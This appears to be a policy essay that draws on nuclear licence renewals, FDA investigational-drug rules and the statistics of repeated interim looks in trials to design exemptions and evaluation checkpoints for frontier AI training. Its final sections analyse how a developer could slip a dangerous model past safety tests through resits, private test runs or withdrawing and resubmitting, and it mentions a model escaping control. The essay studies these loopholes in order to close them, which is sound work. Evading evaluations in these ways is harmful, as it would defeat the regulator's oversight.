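A nuclear plant that applies for renewal on time can keep running past its licence's expiry date while the NRC decides. Under eCFR's *Effect of timely renewal application*, most licence holders must apply at least 30 days before expiry to keep their old licence until the agency makes a final decision, but a nuclear plant must apply at least five years ahead. The licence for Indian Point Unit 2, north of New York City, was due to expire in September 2013. Its owner applied for renewal in 2007, but the state of New York and other opponents contested the application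 for years. By the time the NRC renewed the licence in September 2018, the reactor had run for almost five years past the expiry date. It still closed in 2020, under a settlement.

This default makes sense for electricity, since closing a sound plant because of a backlog would harm its customers. In exchange, the five-year lead gives the regulator time to review the application. The NRC can waive the lead, as it did in 2023 for Diablo Canyon in California, whose owner had planned to close the plant and changed course too late to apply on time.

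Allowing operation to continue while a renewal application is pending is riskier for a training run than for a reactor. Applying five years early takes up an eighth of a 40-year licence, but an eighth of a ninety-day exemption is only about eleven days, which is not long to evaluate a new model. More importantly, a model keeps changing as it trains, while a reactor awaiting a decision operates as it did the year before. An exemption could require an early application without allowing training to continue past the expiry date. A developer that filed on time would lose little if the regulator kept to its schedule, because training could resume from a saved checkpoint.

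The NRC proposed in July 2026 to let license renewals run for up to 40 years. *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, described a path to 100 years of operation. The same package's proposal for early site permits is more interesting for designing an exemption. These permits settle most safety and environmental questions about a location before a company chooses a reactor, and they now last at most 20 years. The NRC would remove the expiry date, but after 20 years it would stop treating the data on earthquakes, weather and population as settled unless the holder updated them. A similar rule for AI might keep an approval in force only while its latest evaluation results are less than, say, two months old.

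### Limits counted in neutrons

The steel vessel around the core is the part of a reactor that is hardest to replace. Neutrons from the chain reaction gradually make the steel more brittle. If cold water floods the vessel in an emergency while it is hot and still under pressure, brittle steel can crack where tough steel would stretch slightly. Engineers describe the steel's condition with a reference temperature, below which it is liable to break. Neutron exposure raises that temperature.

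NRC guidance contains a formula for the increase, in degrees Fahrenheit:

increase = C × f^(0.28 − 0.10 × log₁₀ f)

Here f is the number of fast neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre of steel, in units of 10¹⁹, and C depends on how much copper and nickel the steel contains. For a weld that runs along the length of the vessel, the NRC's screening limit is 270°F (132°C). For an imaginary weld with a starting temperature of 0°F, a C of 200°F and a safety margin of 56°F, the increase at an f of 0.64 is 175°F, which gives 231°F with the margin. At an f of 1.28 the increase is about 214°F, which brings the total almost exactly to the limit. The operator would then have to show by a more detailed analysis that the vessel was still safe, reduce the exposure, or stop.

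Operators express this exposure in effective full-power years. One such year is the energy the reactor would produce in a year at full power, however long it takes to produce it. If the imaginary weld receives 0.04 units of exposure in each effective full-power year, it reaches its limit after 32 of them. A plant that averages 90 per cent of full power reaches that point in under 36 calendar years, and one that averages 60 per cent, as many American plants did around 1980, needs about 53. Two identical reactors with the same licence dates could be in quite different condition. The charts that show operators the allowed combinations of pressure and temperature are valid up to a stated number of effective full-power years, and the operator needs new ones before the plant passes that number.

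A limit in effective full-power years comes closest to a compute budget, and both measure something slightly different from what matters. An operator can put older, weaker fuel at the edge of the core so that fewer neutrons reach the vessel, and the steel then ages less per effective full-power year. This arrangement makes the limit safer, whereas better training algorithms make a compute budget looser.

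Plants also hang samples of the vessel's steel nearer the core, where neutrons hit them faster than the wall, and take them out every few years for testing to predict the wall's later condition. Predictions from the formula and the samples can still be wrong or too cautious, and the NRC has revised its methods. The Palisades plant in Michigan was expected to reach its limit in 2017, but in 2015 the NRC allowed it to use a newer analysis that gave it more time.

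British regulators have set a permission to end after a measured amount of use. The reactor cores at the Hunterston B plant in Scotland were made of graphite bricks, which crack as they age, and by 2018 inspectors had found hundreds of cracks. The ONR allowed one reactor to restart in August 2019, but only until its lifetime heat output reached a little over 16 terawatt-days, which gave it roughly four months of running. The company then had to stop, inspect the bricks again and make a new case. The ONR based the limit on how many more cracks could appear before the next inspection, so the budget and the evaluation checkpoint depended on each other.

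### Ten-yearly reviews with no end date

France and the United Kingdom don't put an expiry date on a reactor's licence. In both countries the operator has to carry out a thorough safety review every ten years, and the regulator can demand improvements or refuse to let the plant continue. British operators also have to shut their reactors down periodically for inspection, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can require them to get its consent before restarting.

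The reviews are stricter than an American licence renewal because they compare the plant with modern standards as well as with its original design. In 2021 the French regulator set conditions for running the country's 32 oldest reactors past 40 years, the lifetime their designers had assumed. It required the operator, EDF, to bring their safety closer to that of the newest French design. American companies do not have to meet a similar requirement to renew a licence.

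The American expiry date is better at stopping a plant whose owner does nothing, since a company that fails to apply for renewal has to close the plant. Without an expiry date, the regulator has to decide to act against a running plant with workers, customers and political allies. The ten-year review makes this easier because the company has to reopen the question on a schedule, but the regulator still has to say no. Under a training moratorium, where the regulator may be new and the developers rich, an exemption that ends automatically seems safer, and a new one could require a demanding review.

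### Deadlines for the regulator

All these stages take time, and the US government now considers them too slow. President Trump's order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), told the NRC to decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. The agency may pause the deadlines only when the applicant is at fault. To enforce them, the order called for a cap on the fees that the NRC charges by the hour, so that a slow review would eventually cost the agency money. The order does not make approval automatic if the NRC misses a deadline.

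The NRC has introduced the changes separately. The fee caps in its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) took effect on 17 August 2026. In October the NRC finished a rule that sets completion times for contested hearings, about a year for most cases and six months for the simplest, and starts the hearings while staff are still reviewing the application, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). In November the agency restricted its independent committee of reactor experts to novel or safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

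The order also gave the NRC 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to rewrite its rulebook. Power Magazine reported that by July, Nieh hoped the Commission would review the largest of the new rules around the end of the year or early in 2027, which would miss the deadline.

In the order, Trump says that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to complete, but that only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. He blames the NRC, which he says guards against remote risks and earns fees from delay. The history of those two reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4, only partly supports him. The company applied for the combined licence in March 2008 and received it in under four years, but building Unit 3 then took more than a decade. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors and was managing the construction, went bankrupt in 2017. By 2022, two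 of the co-owners had sued Georgia Power, the largest owner, and Industrial Info Resources, a market-research firm, estimated the cost of the two units at $32–34 billion.

At the NRC's current rate of $337 an hour (*NRC news*, Nuclear News, 2026), even 100,000 hours of review would cost only $33.7 million in fees, about a tenth of one per cent of the Vogtle estimate. Delay costs much more, because the company pays interest on its loans while it waits. The NRC concedes that some of the design changes it had to approve at Vogtle may not have mattered for safety, and it proposes to let companies make more such changes without its approval. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, warned in 2025 that the order would weaken independent oversight. The order does shorten deadlines and cut staff, although it allows the teams that license new reactors to grow.

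The early results are good for renewals. The NRC approved second renewals for the Hatch and Robinson plants in 2026 after reviews of 12 months or less, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). But both plants have decades of operating records, so these reviews are weak evidence that the agency could review an unfamiliar design as quickly. An October 2026 NRC rule is meant to avoid collecting the same evidence twice. It lets a company rely on earlier authorisation and testing of its design by the Energy Department or the military, provided that the company explains what has changed.

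### What a training run could borrow

The procedures of reactor licensing carry over best to AI training. A regulator could agree the tests and pass marks with a developer before training starts, as the NRC does in a combined licence, so that only the results are open to dispute. It could start the exemption period on the first day of training and set a separate date by which training must begin. It could require predictions at each plateau and treat an unexpected result as a reason to stop, even when the score looks harmless. The 96-hour wait at Vermont Yankee is a better model for timing than the NRC's 180-day notices, because a frontier run may last only a few months.

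Engineers can list what might go wrong in a familiar type of reactor, so a list of acceptance criteria can come close to being sufficient. No one can write such a list for a general-purpose model because its abilities are hard to foresee. The NRC's staff also used what they had learned from Vogtle 3 on Vogtle 4, which has the same design, but a frontier training run seldom repeats the design of an earlier one.

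A reactor at 5 per cent of full power is also very different from a model that has used 5 per cent of its compute budget. The reactor contains far less of the short-lived radioactive material that would heat the fuel after a shutdown than it would at full power, so operators can learn from it at much lower risk. In a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 5 per cent is 5 × 10²⁴, more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. A developer that first tested its model at that point would already have a model of considerable ability.

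Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction by inserting the control rods. A paused training run, however, leaves the developer with a usable model, so a hold point in training would have to stop the chips and also restrict access to the saved checkpoints.

Even for reactors, testing at power plateaus is not fully reliable. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 happened during a safety test at about 200 megawatts of heat, some 6 per cent of full power, because that Soviet design was least stable at low power. Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania had passed all its start-up tests and been in commercial operation for three months when its core partly melted in March 1979. A valve had stuck open and the operators misread their instruments, a combination that the tests had not covered. The NRC then stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year while it worked out what it had missed,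 although the waiting applicants had done nothing wrong. A training regulator would need the same power to hold every exemption when one run revealed a danger that the tests had not covered.

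## Phased approval of drug trials

A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it can't get approval until it has tried the medicine on people. The law therefore exempts a drug under investigation from the approval rule once the company has an investigational new drug application, or IND, in effect. An older name for the document, "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug", still appears in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*. An IND has no end date, and what the company may do next depends mostly on what it has learned so far.

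### Silence starts a trial but does not restart one

From 1938 a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and it could start selling the drug if the agency did not refuse within 60 days. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects. But the law exempted experimental use with hardly any supervision, and the manufacturer had already given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors to try on their patients. *Certified Safe* counts 17 abnormal births caused by the drug in the United States. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days to review a drug and required its approval before the drug could be sold. The agency then wrote the trial rules that today's IND is based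 on.

A company now sends the FDA its animal results, its manufacturing details and a plan for the first study. The study may begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects. Unlike the agency in the 30-day version of the MIRI draft, the FDA can't extend the period just by giving notice. It has to issue an order, called a clinical hold, and give its reasons.

The FDA may put a phase 1 study on hold if, for example, the participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk, the doctors lack the right training, or the application doesn't contain enough information to judge the risks. Officials can give the order by telephone and have up to 30 days to explain it in writing. If the study is already running, the company must stop recruiting and normally has to take patients off the drug.

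When the FDA revised these rules in 1987, one commenter wanted most holds to take effect only after the company had exhausted its appeals. The agency replied in *new drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 3* that reviewers have little time, because a study may begin 30 days after notice and may then change considerably. The FDA can let a study begin without explicit approval because it can stop the study immediately.

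After a hold, the company sends a full response and the FDA has 30 days to answer it, but the company may not resume until the agency tells it to, even if the agency misses its deadline. It is sensible that silence lets a new trial begin but doesn't let a halted one resume. A new trial has shown no sign of trouble, so a slow regulator shouldn't block it, whereas a hold means that somebody has found a problem. A training exemption could use the same defaults. A routine run could begin if the regulator didn't respond in time, but after a bad test result the developer would need explicit approval to continue.

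### What each phase has to find out

Companies usually test a new drug in three phases. The table gives the typical number of people in each phase and the main question, both from eCFR. The last column comes from counts that BIO, an American biotechnology trade association, published for 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | People | Main question | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80 | How does the body handle the drug, and what side effects appear as the dose rises? | 52% |
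| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it work against a particular disease, and what are the common short-term risks? | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 58% |
| FDA review | No new participants | Does the evidence justify selling it? | 91% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives a drug entering phase 1 about an 8 per cent chance of reaching the market. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review, puts the chance at about 10 per cent. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* also found 10 per cent, with 27 approvals from 261 first trials begun in the United States between 2007 and 2017. Most of the other drugs in that study were still in development or had unknown outcomes, so the final share may be higher.

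Phase 2 stops the most drugs because it is the first serious test of whether they work. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that drugs designed with AI passed phase 1 about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, well above the usual rate, but passed phase 2 only about 40 per cent of the time, which is close to normal. The sample was small, at around sixty molecules. AI seems to be good at producing molecules that the body tolerates, but these may still act on the wrong biological target. A regulator of training runs should likewise expect a good result on one kind of test to be a poor predictor of the result on the next.

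The phases are less strictly separated than the table suggests. One IND can cover several phases, and the phases may overlap. To start phase 3, a company sends the FDA a new protocol and gets an ethics committee's approval, without a second 30-day wait. It may ask for a meeting at the end of phase 2, which mainly benefits the company. The two sides agree on the design of the phase 3 studies and record it in minutes. If the company follows that design, the FDA presumes it is good enough to support approval, unless a significant scientific development intervenes. Under the rule, scheduling the meeting should not delay phase 3.

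The American system has no hold points between phases. The FDA can put a phase 2 or 3 study on hold if its design is clearly deficient, but companies follow the sequence mostly because they need approval to sell the drug at the end. A company that rushed into phase 3 would risk spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug it couldn't sell. This incentive would be much weaker for an AI developer that wanted to use an exempted model internally, because it could benefit from the model without applying to release it. An evaluation checkpoint during training would therefore need to be stricter than the boundary between two drug phases.

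### Yearly reviews and lapse through disuse

An IND has no expiry date, but an ethics committee's approval of a trial does. The committee, which American rules call an institutional review board, must review each ongoing trial at least once a year, and more often if the risk justifies it. If the committee doesn't renew its approval in time, the approval expires and the research must stop, except for participants whom stopping would harm. The company must also send the FDA a report within 60 days of each anniversary of the IND. The report lists deaths, dropouts and the most serious side effects, and includes a new plan to replace last year's. The FDA may terminate an IND if the company doesn't submit an accurate report.

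If nobody has joined a study for two years, or if all the studies have been on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the IND inactive. To start again, the company must submit a new protocol and wait another 30 days. After five years of inactivity, the agency may terminate the IND.

In the European Union, the authorisation for a trial expires in a country if no participant has joined there within two years, unless the country grants an extension. If the country's regulator never answered the application, the two years run from its deadline for answering. The European rule is stronger than the American one because it applies automatically, but it affects only trials that never started in that country, while the American rule can also cover trials that started and then stalled. A training exemption could combine the American rule with the start-by date that nuclear permits suggest. It could become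 inactive if the chips stood idle for, say, two months, and require a new review before training resumed.

Drug law also addresses trials that go on too long. A company must not "unduly prolong" an investigation once the results seem sufficient to support an application for approval. The FDA wants to prevent companies from supplying a drug indefinitely under the exemption. For the same reason, a company needs the agency's permission to charge for an experimental drug, and when patients receive the drug outside a trial, the company must renew that permission at least once a year. The rule against prolonging trials is probably hard to enforce because "unduly" is vague. Still, an exemption can end when its purpose is met, rather than on a fixed date. Once a drug company's protein model predicts binding accurately enough for its stated use, the company has no further claim to the exemption, even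 if some of its compute budget remains.

### Why volunteers no longer get a new drug together

In March 2006 a research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave six healthy men the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease, and gave two more men a placebo. Staff dosed the volunteers about ten minutes apart. Within roughly 90 minutes of their doses, all six men given the antibody were having a violent immune reaction, and their organs soon began to fail. They all survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

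The British regulator had approved the trial, and investigators found no manufacturing or dosing error that could explain the reaction. The men had received one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Later laboratory work traced the difference to a type of immune cell that carries the antibody's target in humans but not in those monkeys, which is why the animal tests did not predict the reaction.

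The volunteers received their doses so close together that the first man's reaction came too late to protect the others. European guidance now calls for giving a new drug to one person first, usually with one other on placebo, and waiting, often a day or more, before dosing the rest of the group. It also recommends basing the first dose on the smallest amount expected to have any effect in humans, not only on the largest amount that animals tolerate. Researchers who tested the same antibody again some years later started with a thousandth of the London dose.

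Waiting a day would have delayed the trial only slightly and might have reduced the number of injured men from six to one. The interval between exposures has to be longer than the harm takes to appear. The same applies to a training run that continues during testing. In three days of tests, a run at 10²⁰ FLOP per second would use another 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP before anyone knew the result. The developer would have to stop the chips, test more quickly, or test often enough that the extra training did not matter.

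### Complaints that the phases are slow

*Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* reports that phases 2 and 3 typically take 6.7 years when companies run them in sequence. It assumes 37 months for a design that combines the two, based on a trial platform for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. Drug development has also become more expensive. The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold over roughly six decades, according to the review that gave the 10 per cent success rate. The phases can't explain the whole decline, because they have stayed much the same since the 1960s while it continued, although the trials within them have grown.

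The regulator's own 30 days are just over 1 per cent of 6.7 years, and recruiting patients takes much longer. In a survey of cancer trials from the 1970s, Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, found that the median trial would need more than four years to recruit all its patients. The complaint that the phases are rigid is also weak, since the rules already let them overlap. Critics have a stronger case about the preparation before the 30 days begin. The FDA (2026) concedes that first trials in humans may take up to two years to complete in the United States and are much faster in China and Australia.

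The agency's recent changes concentrate on that early stage and are part of Operation TrialBlazer, a programme of the Department of Health and Human Services. In June, FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) clarified how much manufacturing data a phase 1 application needs. Some companies had been submitting more than necessary, and the agency thinks sending only the required data can save them 6 to 12 months. In September the agency opened a pilot in which drug companies work with research institutions and submit parts of an application as they finish them. Reviewers can then raise problems before the 30-day clock starts, which should make holds less likely. Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, doubts that the programme will be enough to catch up with China.

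None of this removes a phase or lengthens the 30 days after which a trial may proceed if the regulator has not objected. Early submission would also suit a training exemption, because a regulator could examine the data, code and planned tests while the developer waited for its chips. The regulator could then use the 30 days for whatever remained in dispute.

### How repeated looks produce false results

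Researchers can also shorten a trial by looking at the results before it ends. If the new treatment is clearly better, the patients on the old one should get it, and if it is clearly useless, nobody should keep taking it. But checking the results frequently makes a false finding more likely.

Medical researchers conventionally accept a difference between two treatments if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, is below 0.05. If they test once, at the end of the trial, a useless treatment has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work. That chance rises if they test repeatedly as results arrive and stop the trial whenever the p-value falls below 0.05. The measured difference fluctuates even when the treatments are equally effective, so each test is another opportunity to mistake a random high point for a success.

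According to Pocock, the chance of a false positive with equally spaced looks rises from 5 per cent with one look to 8 per cent with two, 14 per cent with five and 19 per cent with ten. With a thousand looks it is 53 per cent, and somebody who never stopped looking would be certain to find a difference eventually. In five separate trials, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. It is lower for five looks at a single trial because each look includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, gives 19 per cent for five looks, which is Pocock's figure for ten.

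Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of two treatments that each had a 30 per cent success rate. With 143 patients in each group, one group had 45 successes and the other 29, and the p-value was 0.042. Researchers who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the treatments differed. At the end of the trial, the gap was still 16 successes but the groups were much larger, and the p-value was 0.212.

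Pocock's remedy is to fix the number of looks at the data in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. With five looks, the p-value has to fall below 0.0158 at one of them, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5 per cent. Pocock applied this to a lymphoma trial with five looks. By the last look, 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination had responded, against 23 of 67 on the other. Although the p-value of about 0.04 would have counted as a success in a trial with a single look, the result was interesting but inconclusive under the stricter rule.

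The problem was common then. Of the 40 trial organisers who answered Pocock's survey, 33 had looked at their results partway through, and most of those who reported on stopping rules had none.

### Spending the false-positive allowance

Pocock's first method needs evenly spaced looks at the data. In 1983 the statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed a more flexible approach. A formula called an alpha-spending function sets how much of the allowed 5 per cent chance of a false positive ("alpha") the researchers may have used by any point in the trial. They can then look at the data whenever they like, as long as they don't let the results influence the timing.

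The two best-known functions appear in *A studentized permutation test in group sequential designs* (2024). One imitates Pocock's method, and the other imitates a stricter one by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming. If t is the fraction of the trial's information collected so far, then for a two-sided test (one that looks for a difference in either direction) with a 5 per cent allowance:

Pocock: amount spent = 0.05 × ln(1 + 1.718t)

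O'Brien–Fleming: amount spent = 4 × [1 − Φ(2.241 ÷ √t)]

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal (bell curve) variable falls below x. Both functions spend nothing at t = 0 and all 0.05 at t = 1, but they differ greatly in between.

Halfway through, t is 0.5. For Pocock, ln(1.859) is 0.620, and multiplying by 0.05 gives 0.031, so the researchers have already spent more than three-fifths of their allowance. For O'Brien–Fleming, 2.241 divided by 0.707 is 3.17. A normal variable exceeds that with probability 0.00076, and four times this is 0.0031, about 6 per cent of the allowance. (The version for a one-sided test spends 0.0056.)

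If the halfway look is the first, the alpha spent there is also the p-value threshold for stopping. An O'Brien–Fleming trial stops halfway only if the p-value is below 0.0031, and its final threshold is about 0.049, almost the same as with no interim look. A Pocock trial can stop halfway if the p-value is below 0.031, but its final threshold is about 0.028. *Effect of Helicobacter pylori eradication on remnant stomach neoplasms after curative gastrectomy*, a stomach-cancer trial protocol, uses the O'Brien–Fleming function with one interim look at half the expected cases, giving thresholds of 0.003 and 0.049.

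Researchers most often choose O'Brien–Fleming, according to *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025). Stopping a trial early leaves less evidence about side effects, so they want to see a very large benefit before they do it. Stallard, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, compared these rules with Bayesian ones, which update an initial opinion as data arrive. If the Bayesian researcher requires the same degree of confidence at every look at the data, O'Brien–Fleming corresponds to starting with a very strong belief that the treatment doesn't work, and Pocock to starting with no opinion.

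A lenient rule for stopping a trial early can be the right one. Brazilian researchers tested an operation that removes the clot causing a stroke, and planned to check the results once a quarter of their 690 patients had completed 90 days of follow-up. Ciolino and colleagues report that the trial could stop at that check if the p-value was below 0.0125. It was 0.004, so the trial stopped. The full results for the 221 patients who had joined by then gave a p-value of 0.001. The O'Brien–Fleming formula would have required a p-value below about 0.000015 at the first check, so the trial would have continued and half of the remaining patients would not have had the operation.

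A board of outside experts normally examines the interim results and advises the company on whether to continue. Ciolino and colleagues think the thresholds should generally guide the board without binding it, since the board also has to consider side effects and evidence from other trials. Pocock also recommends some secrecy, because doctors who see promising early figures may treat or recruit patients differently.

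A newer method lets researchers check a trial's results after every patient, without scheduling the checks in advance. They keep a running score, called an e-value, which starts at 1 and works like the winnings from a series of fair bets against the idea that the treatments are the same. If the treatments really are the same, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes how to use these scores. The method usually requires a larger trial to detect the same benefit than a design with a few planned checks.

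### Calendar time and information time

The spending functions depend on how far the trial has progressed. Lan and DeMets (1989), in *Group sequential procedures*, distinguish calendar time, the fraction of the planned duration that has passed, from information time, the fraction of the planned patients or events already observed. In a trial that measures deaths, a year in which few patients die adds little information, even if it uses up much of the schedule.

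This is the choice between a date and a measure of progress, and the two can differ considerably. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients who had recently had a heart attack. Its organisers planned to run it for 48 months from June 1978 and expected 628 deaths. *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* (1996), a software manual, works through a simplified version of the trial's six looks at the data. The score in the table is the standardised difference between the two groups. In a trial with only one look, a score above 1.96 would be significant at the 5 per cent level.

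| Month | Planned time passed | Expected deaths observed | Score | Score needed, calendar time | Score needed, information time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23% | 9% | 1.68 | 2.53 | 2.84 |
| 16 | 33% | 12% | 2.24 | 2.61 | 2.97 |
| 21 | 44% | 20% | 2.37 | 2.57 | 2.79 |
| 28 | 58% | 28% | 2.30 | 2.47 | 2.72 |
| 34 | 71% | 39% | 2.34 | 2.43 | 2.61 |
| 40 | 83% | 51% | 2.82 | 2.38 | 2.54 |

Under the manual's rule, researchers spend the allowance in direct proportion to progress, so by month 40 they have spent 83 per cent of it if progress is measured in calendar time but only 51 per cent if it is measured in information time. The required score is therefore higher in information time at every look. The ordinary threshold of 1.96 would have stopped the trial at month 16, after 77 deaths. Both adjusted rules let it run until month 40, when the score passed both limits. The organisers stopped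 the trial then, in October 1981.

Information time measures what the researchers want to know, but it depends on an estimate of the total number of deaths. The design estimate was 628, but later data suggested that the full trial would have produced only about 400. On that figure, the 318 deaths at the last look were about 80 per cent of the total, close to the 83 per cent of the planned time that had passed. Information time had therefore badly understated progress throughout the trial, while the date was nearly right by luck.

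A trial that ends on a fixed date always has this problem, because nobody knows in advance how many deaths it will observe. *Implementation of Group Sequential Logrank Tests in a Maximum Duration Trial* estimates progress from the total time that patients have spent in the trial. Researchers can also combine dates with event counts. One option in *A unified framework for weighted parametric group sequential design (WPGSD)* (2021) allots a false-positive probability of 0.001 to each of several fixed dates and saves the rest until the trial has collected enough events.

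A compute budget avoids part of the difficulty because the rule itself sets the total. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and the developer has used 4 × 10²⁵, the run has used 40 per cent of its allowance. A regulator would want to know what fraction of the way the run has come towards a dangerous ability, but the total compute needed to reach one is a guess, as the 628 deaths were. If the regulator plans five evaluations on the assumption that danger begins near 10²⁶ FLOP, and it actually begins near 3 × 10²⁵, most of the evaluations will come too late. If evaluations are set at fixed dates or fixed amounts of FLOP, the gaps between them at least don't grow when the guess is wrong.

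### Resits of a safety test

In a drug trial, the false positive is a useless drug that appears to work. In an evaluation checkpoint, the error to fear most is a dangerous model that appears safe. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of passing a test that it ought to fail, because of luck in the choice of questions or weak efforts to draw out its abilities. If the developer may try five times and needs to pass only once, and the attempts are independent, the chance that the model gets through is

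1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

If a test catches nine dangerous models out of ten on each attempt, and attempts are independent, about four in ten dangerous models will pass at least once in five attempts. To keep that overall chance at 10 per cent, each attempt could have only about a 2 per cent chance of passing a dangerous model.

Treating the attempts as independent is a simplification. If the developer submits the same copy of the model for the same questions, the second result will mostly repeat the first, and the chance of at least one pass is lower than 0.41. If the developer learns from each failure and adjusts the model to suit the test, the chance can be higher. Suppose the chance of passing rises from 10 per cent at the first attempt to 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent at the next four. The chance of at least one pass is then 85 per cent, though the model may be as dangerous as before.

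Repeated testing makes a dangerous model less likely to be approved if the model has to pass every test. If each test passes a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time, the chance that a model dangerous throughout a run passes five independent tests is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. In practice the tests would miss some of the same dangers, so the protection would be much weaker. Requiring a pass on every test also makes harmless models more likely to be rejected. If each test wrongly fails a harmless model 5 per cent of the time, the model will fail at least one of the five 23 per cent of the time. Developers would then ask for resits, with some justification, but a regulator that granted them freely would again make dangerous models more likely to be approved.

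A rule on resits would have to define an attempt and limit how many are allowed. A developer that runs the official test privately until the model does well, and only then submits it, has used several attempts, so the rule would need to count private runs on the same questions or keep the questions secret. It would also have to stop developers from resetting the count. A drug company may withdraw an IND at any time "without prejudice", which does little harm because the FDA still has the safety reports. If an AI developer could withdraw a failed model, train it a little longer and apply again as if it were new, the limit would have no effect. The count should therefore follow the model and any later model built from it.

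The regulator could divide a total allowed risk of passing a dangerous model across the attempts, as trial statisticians do with the risk of a false positive. A total of 10 per cent might allow 5 per cent at the first attempt, 3 per cent at the second and 2 per cent at the third, with a harder pass mark each time. The overall risk can't exceed 10 per cent, whether or not the attempts are independent. But this only works if someone knows how often the test passes a dangerous model, which is far harder to measure than how a p-value behaves when two drugs work equally well. For a new kind of danger, there may be no known dangerous models to try the test on. The developer should also have to explain why the model failed and what it has changed, and an outside tester should use new questions. Trial boards can treat their thresholds as advice because their members shouldn't gain from the result,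 but a developer testing its own model does stand to gain, so its thresholds should be binding.

### Where the drug model fits badly

Drug trials deliberately expose people to a drug because there is no other way to learn how it affects them. The number of people grows as the evidence improves, so a mistake in phase 1 harms only a few volunteers. FDA rules don't require an investigational new drug application for a drug intended solely for laboratory or animal tests, so a chemist can make new molecules without the agency's permission. The closest equivalent in AI is staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few testers, then to some customers, then to everyone. Training is more like making the molecule. A regulator that licenses training assumes that the model is dangerous before its release, because someone could steal it, its developer could misuse it, or it could escape control.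 These harms don't depend on the number of testers, and the people affected wouldn't have consented.

Drug researchers also settle in advance what they will measure. The heart-attack trial counted deaths, and researchers could not switch to a more favorable measure later. Fixed endpoints would miss unforeseen abilities in a general-purpose model, just as a reactor-style list of acceptance criteria would, but another part of drug law carries over well. A company must keep a brochure describing the effects it expects. If a serious reaction isn't in the brochure and there is evidence that the drug caused it, the company must tell the FDA within 15 days, or within seven if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. An AI developer could list the abilities it expects at each stage, much as *Certified Safe* proposes for test scores, and report any dangerous ability missing from the list within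 days. This would work between scheduled tests and would not depend on anyone having thought to test for the ability.

The biggest difference is that a drug stays the same while researchers test it. The 318 deaths counted at the heart-attack trial's last look included the 56 from the first, and all were evidence about the same pill. The phases build on one another for the same reason. If a company changes how it makes a biological drug partway through testing, it has to show that the new version is comparable before it can rely on the old results.

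As noted in the comparison with reactors, a model in training changes between tests, so the regulator can't pool results from 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as a trial statistician would. The arithmetic of repeated looks applies without adjustment only to repeated tests of a single saved checkpoint. Across a whole run, each test would be a small new trial of a model that had never been tested before.

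## Calendar limits in AI waiting periods and fishing seasons

A calendar limit on AI training fixes the number of days but not what the developer does with them, much as a drug trial that ends on a fixed date may produce too few results or more than it needed. No government has put such a limit on a training run. The closest AI proposals, all from 2026, are waiting periods, which require a fixed number of days to pass after a developer finishes a model before the developer may use it for a stated purpose.

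A waiting period sets the earliest date for an action, while an expiry sets the latest. A developer can fit more training into a thirty-day exemption by adding chips, but extra chips don't shorten a thirty-day wait. Proposals for AI waiting periods are still useful evidence about calendar time because they specify when counting starts and what must stop in the meantime, and some include estimates of how much difference a few weeks would make. Fishing seasons provide the best evidence about rules that make people rush before a permission expires.

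### Waiting periods of 14 days to nine months

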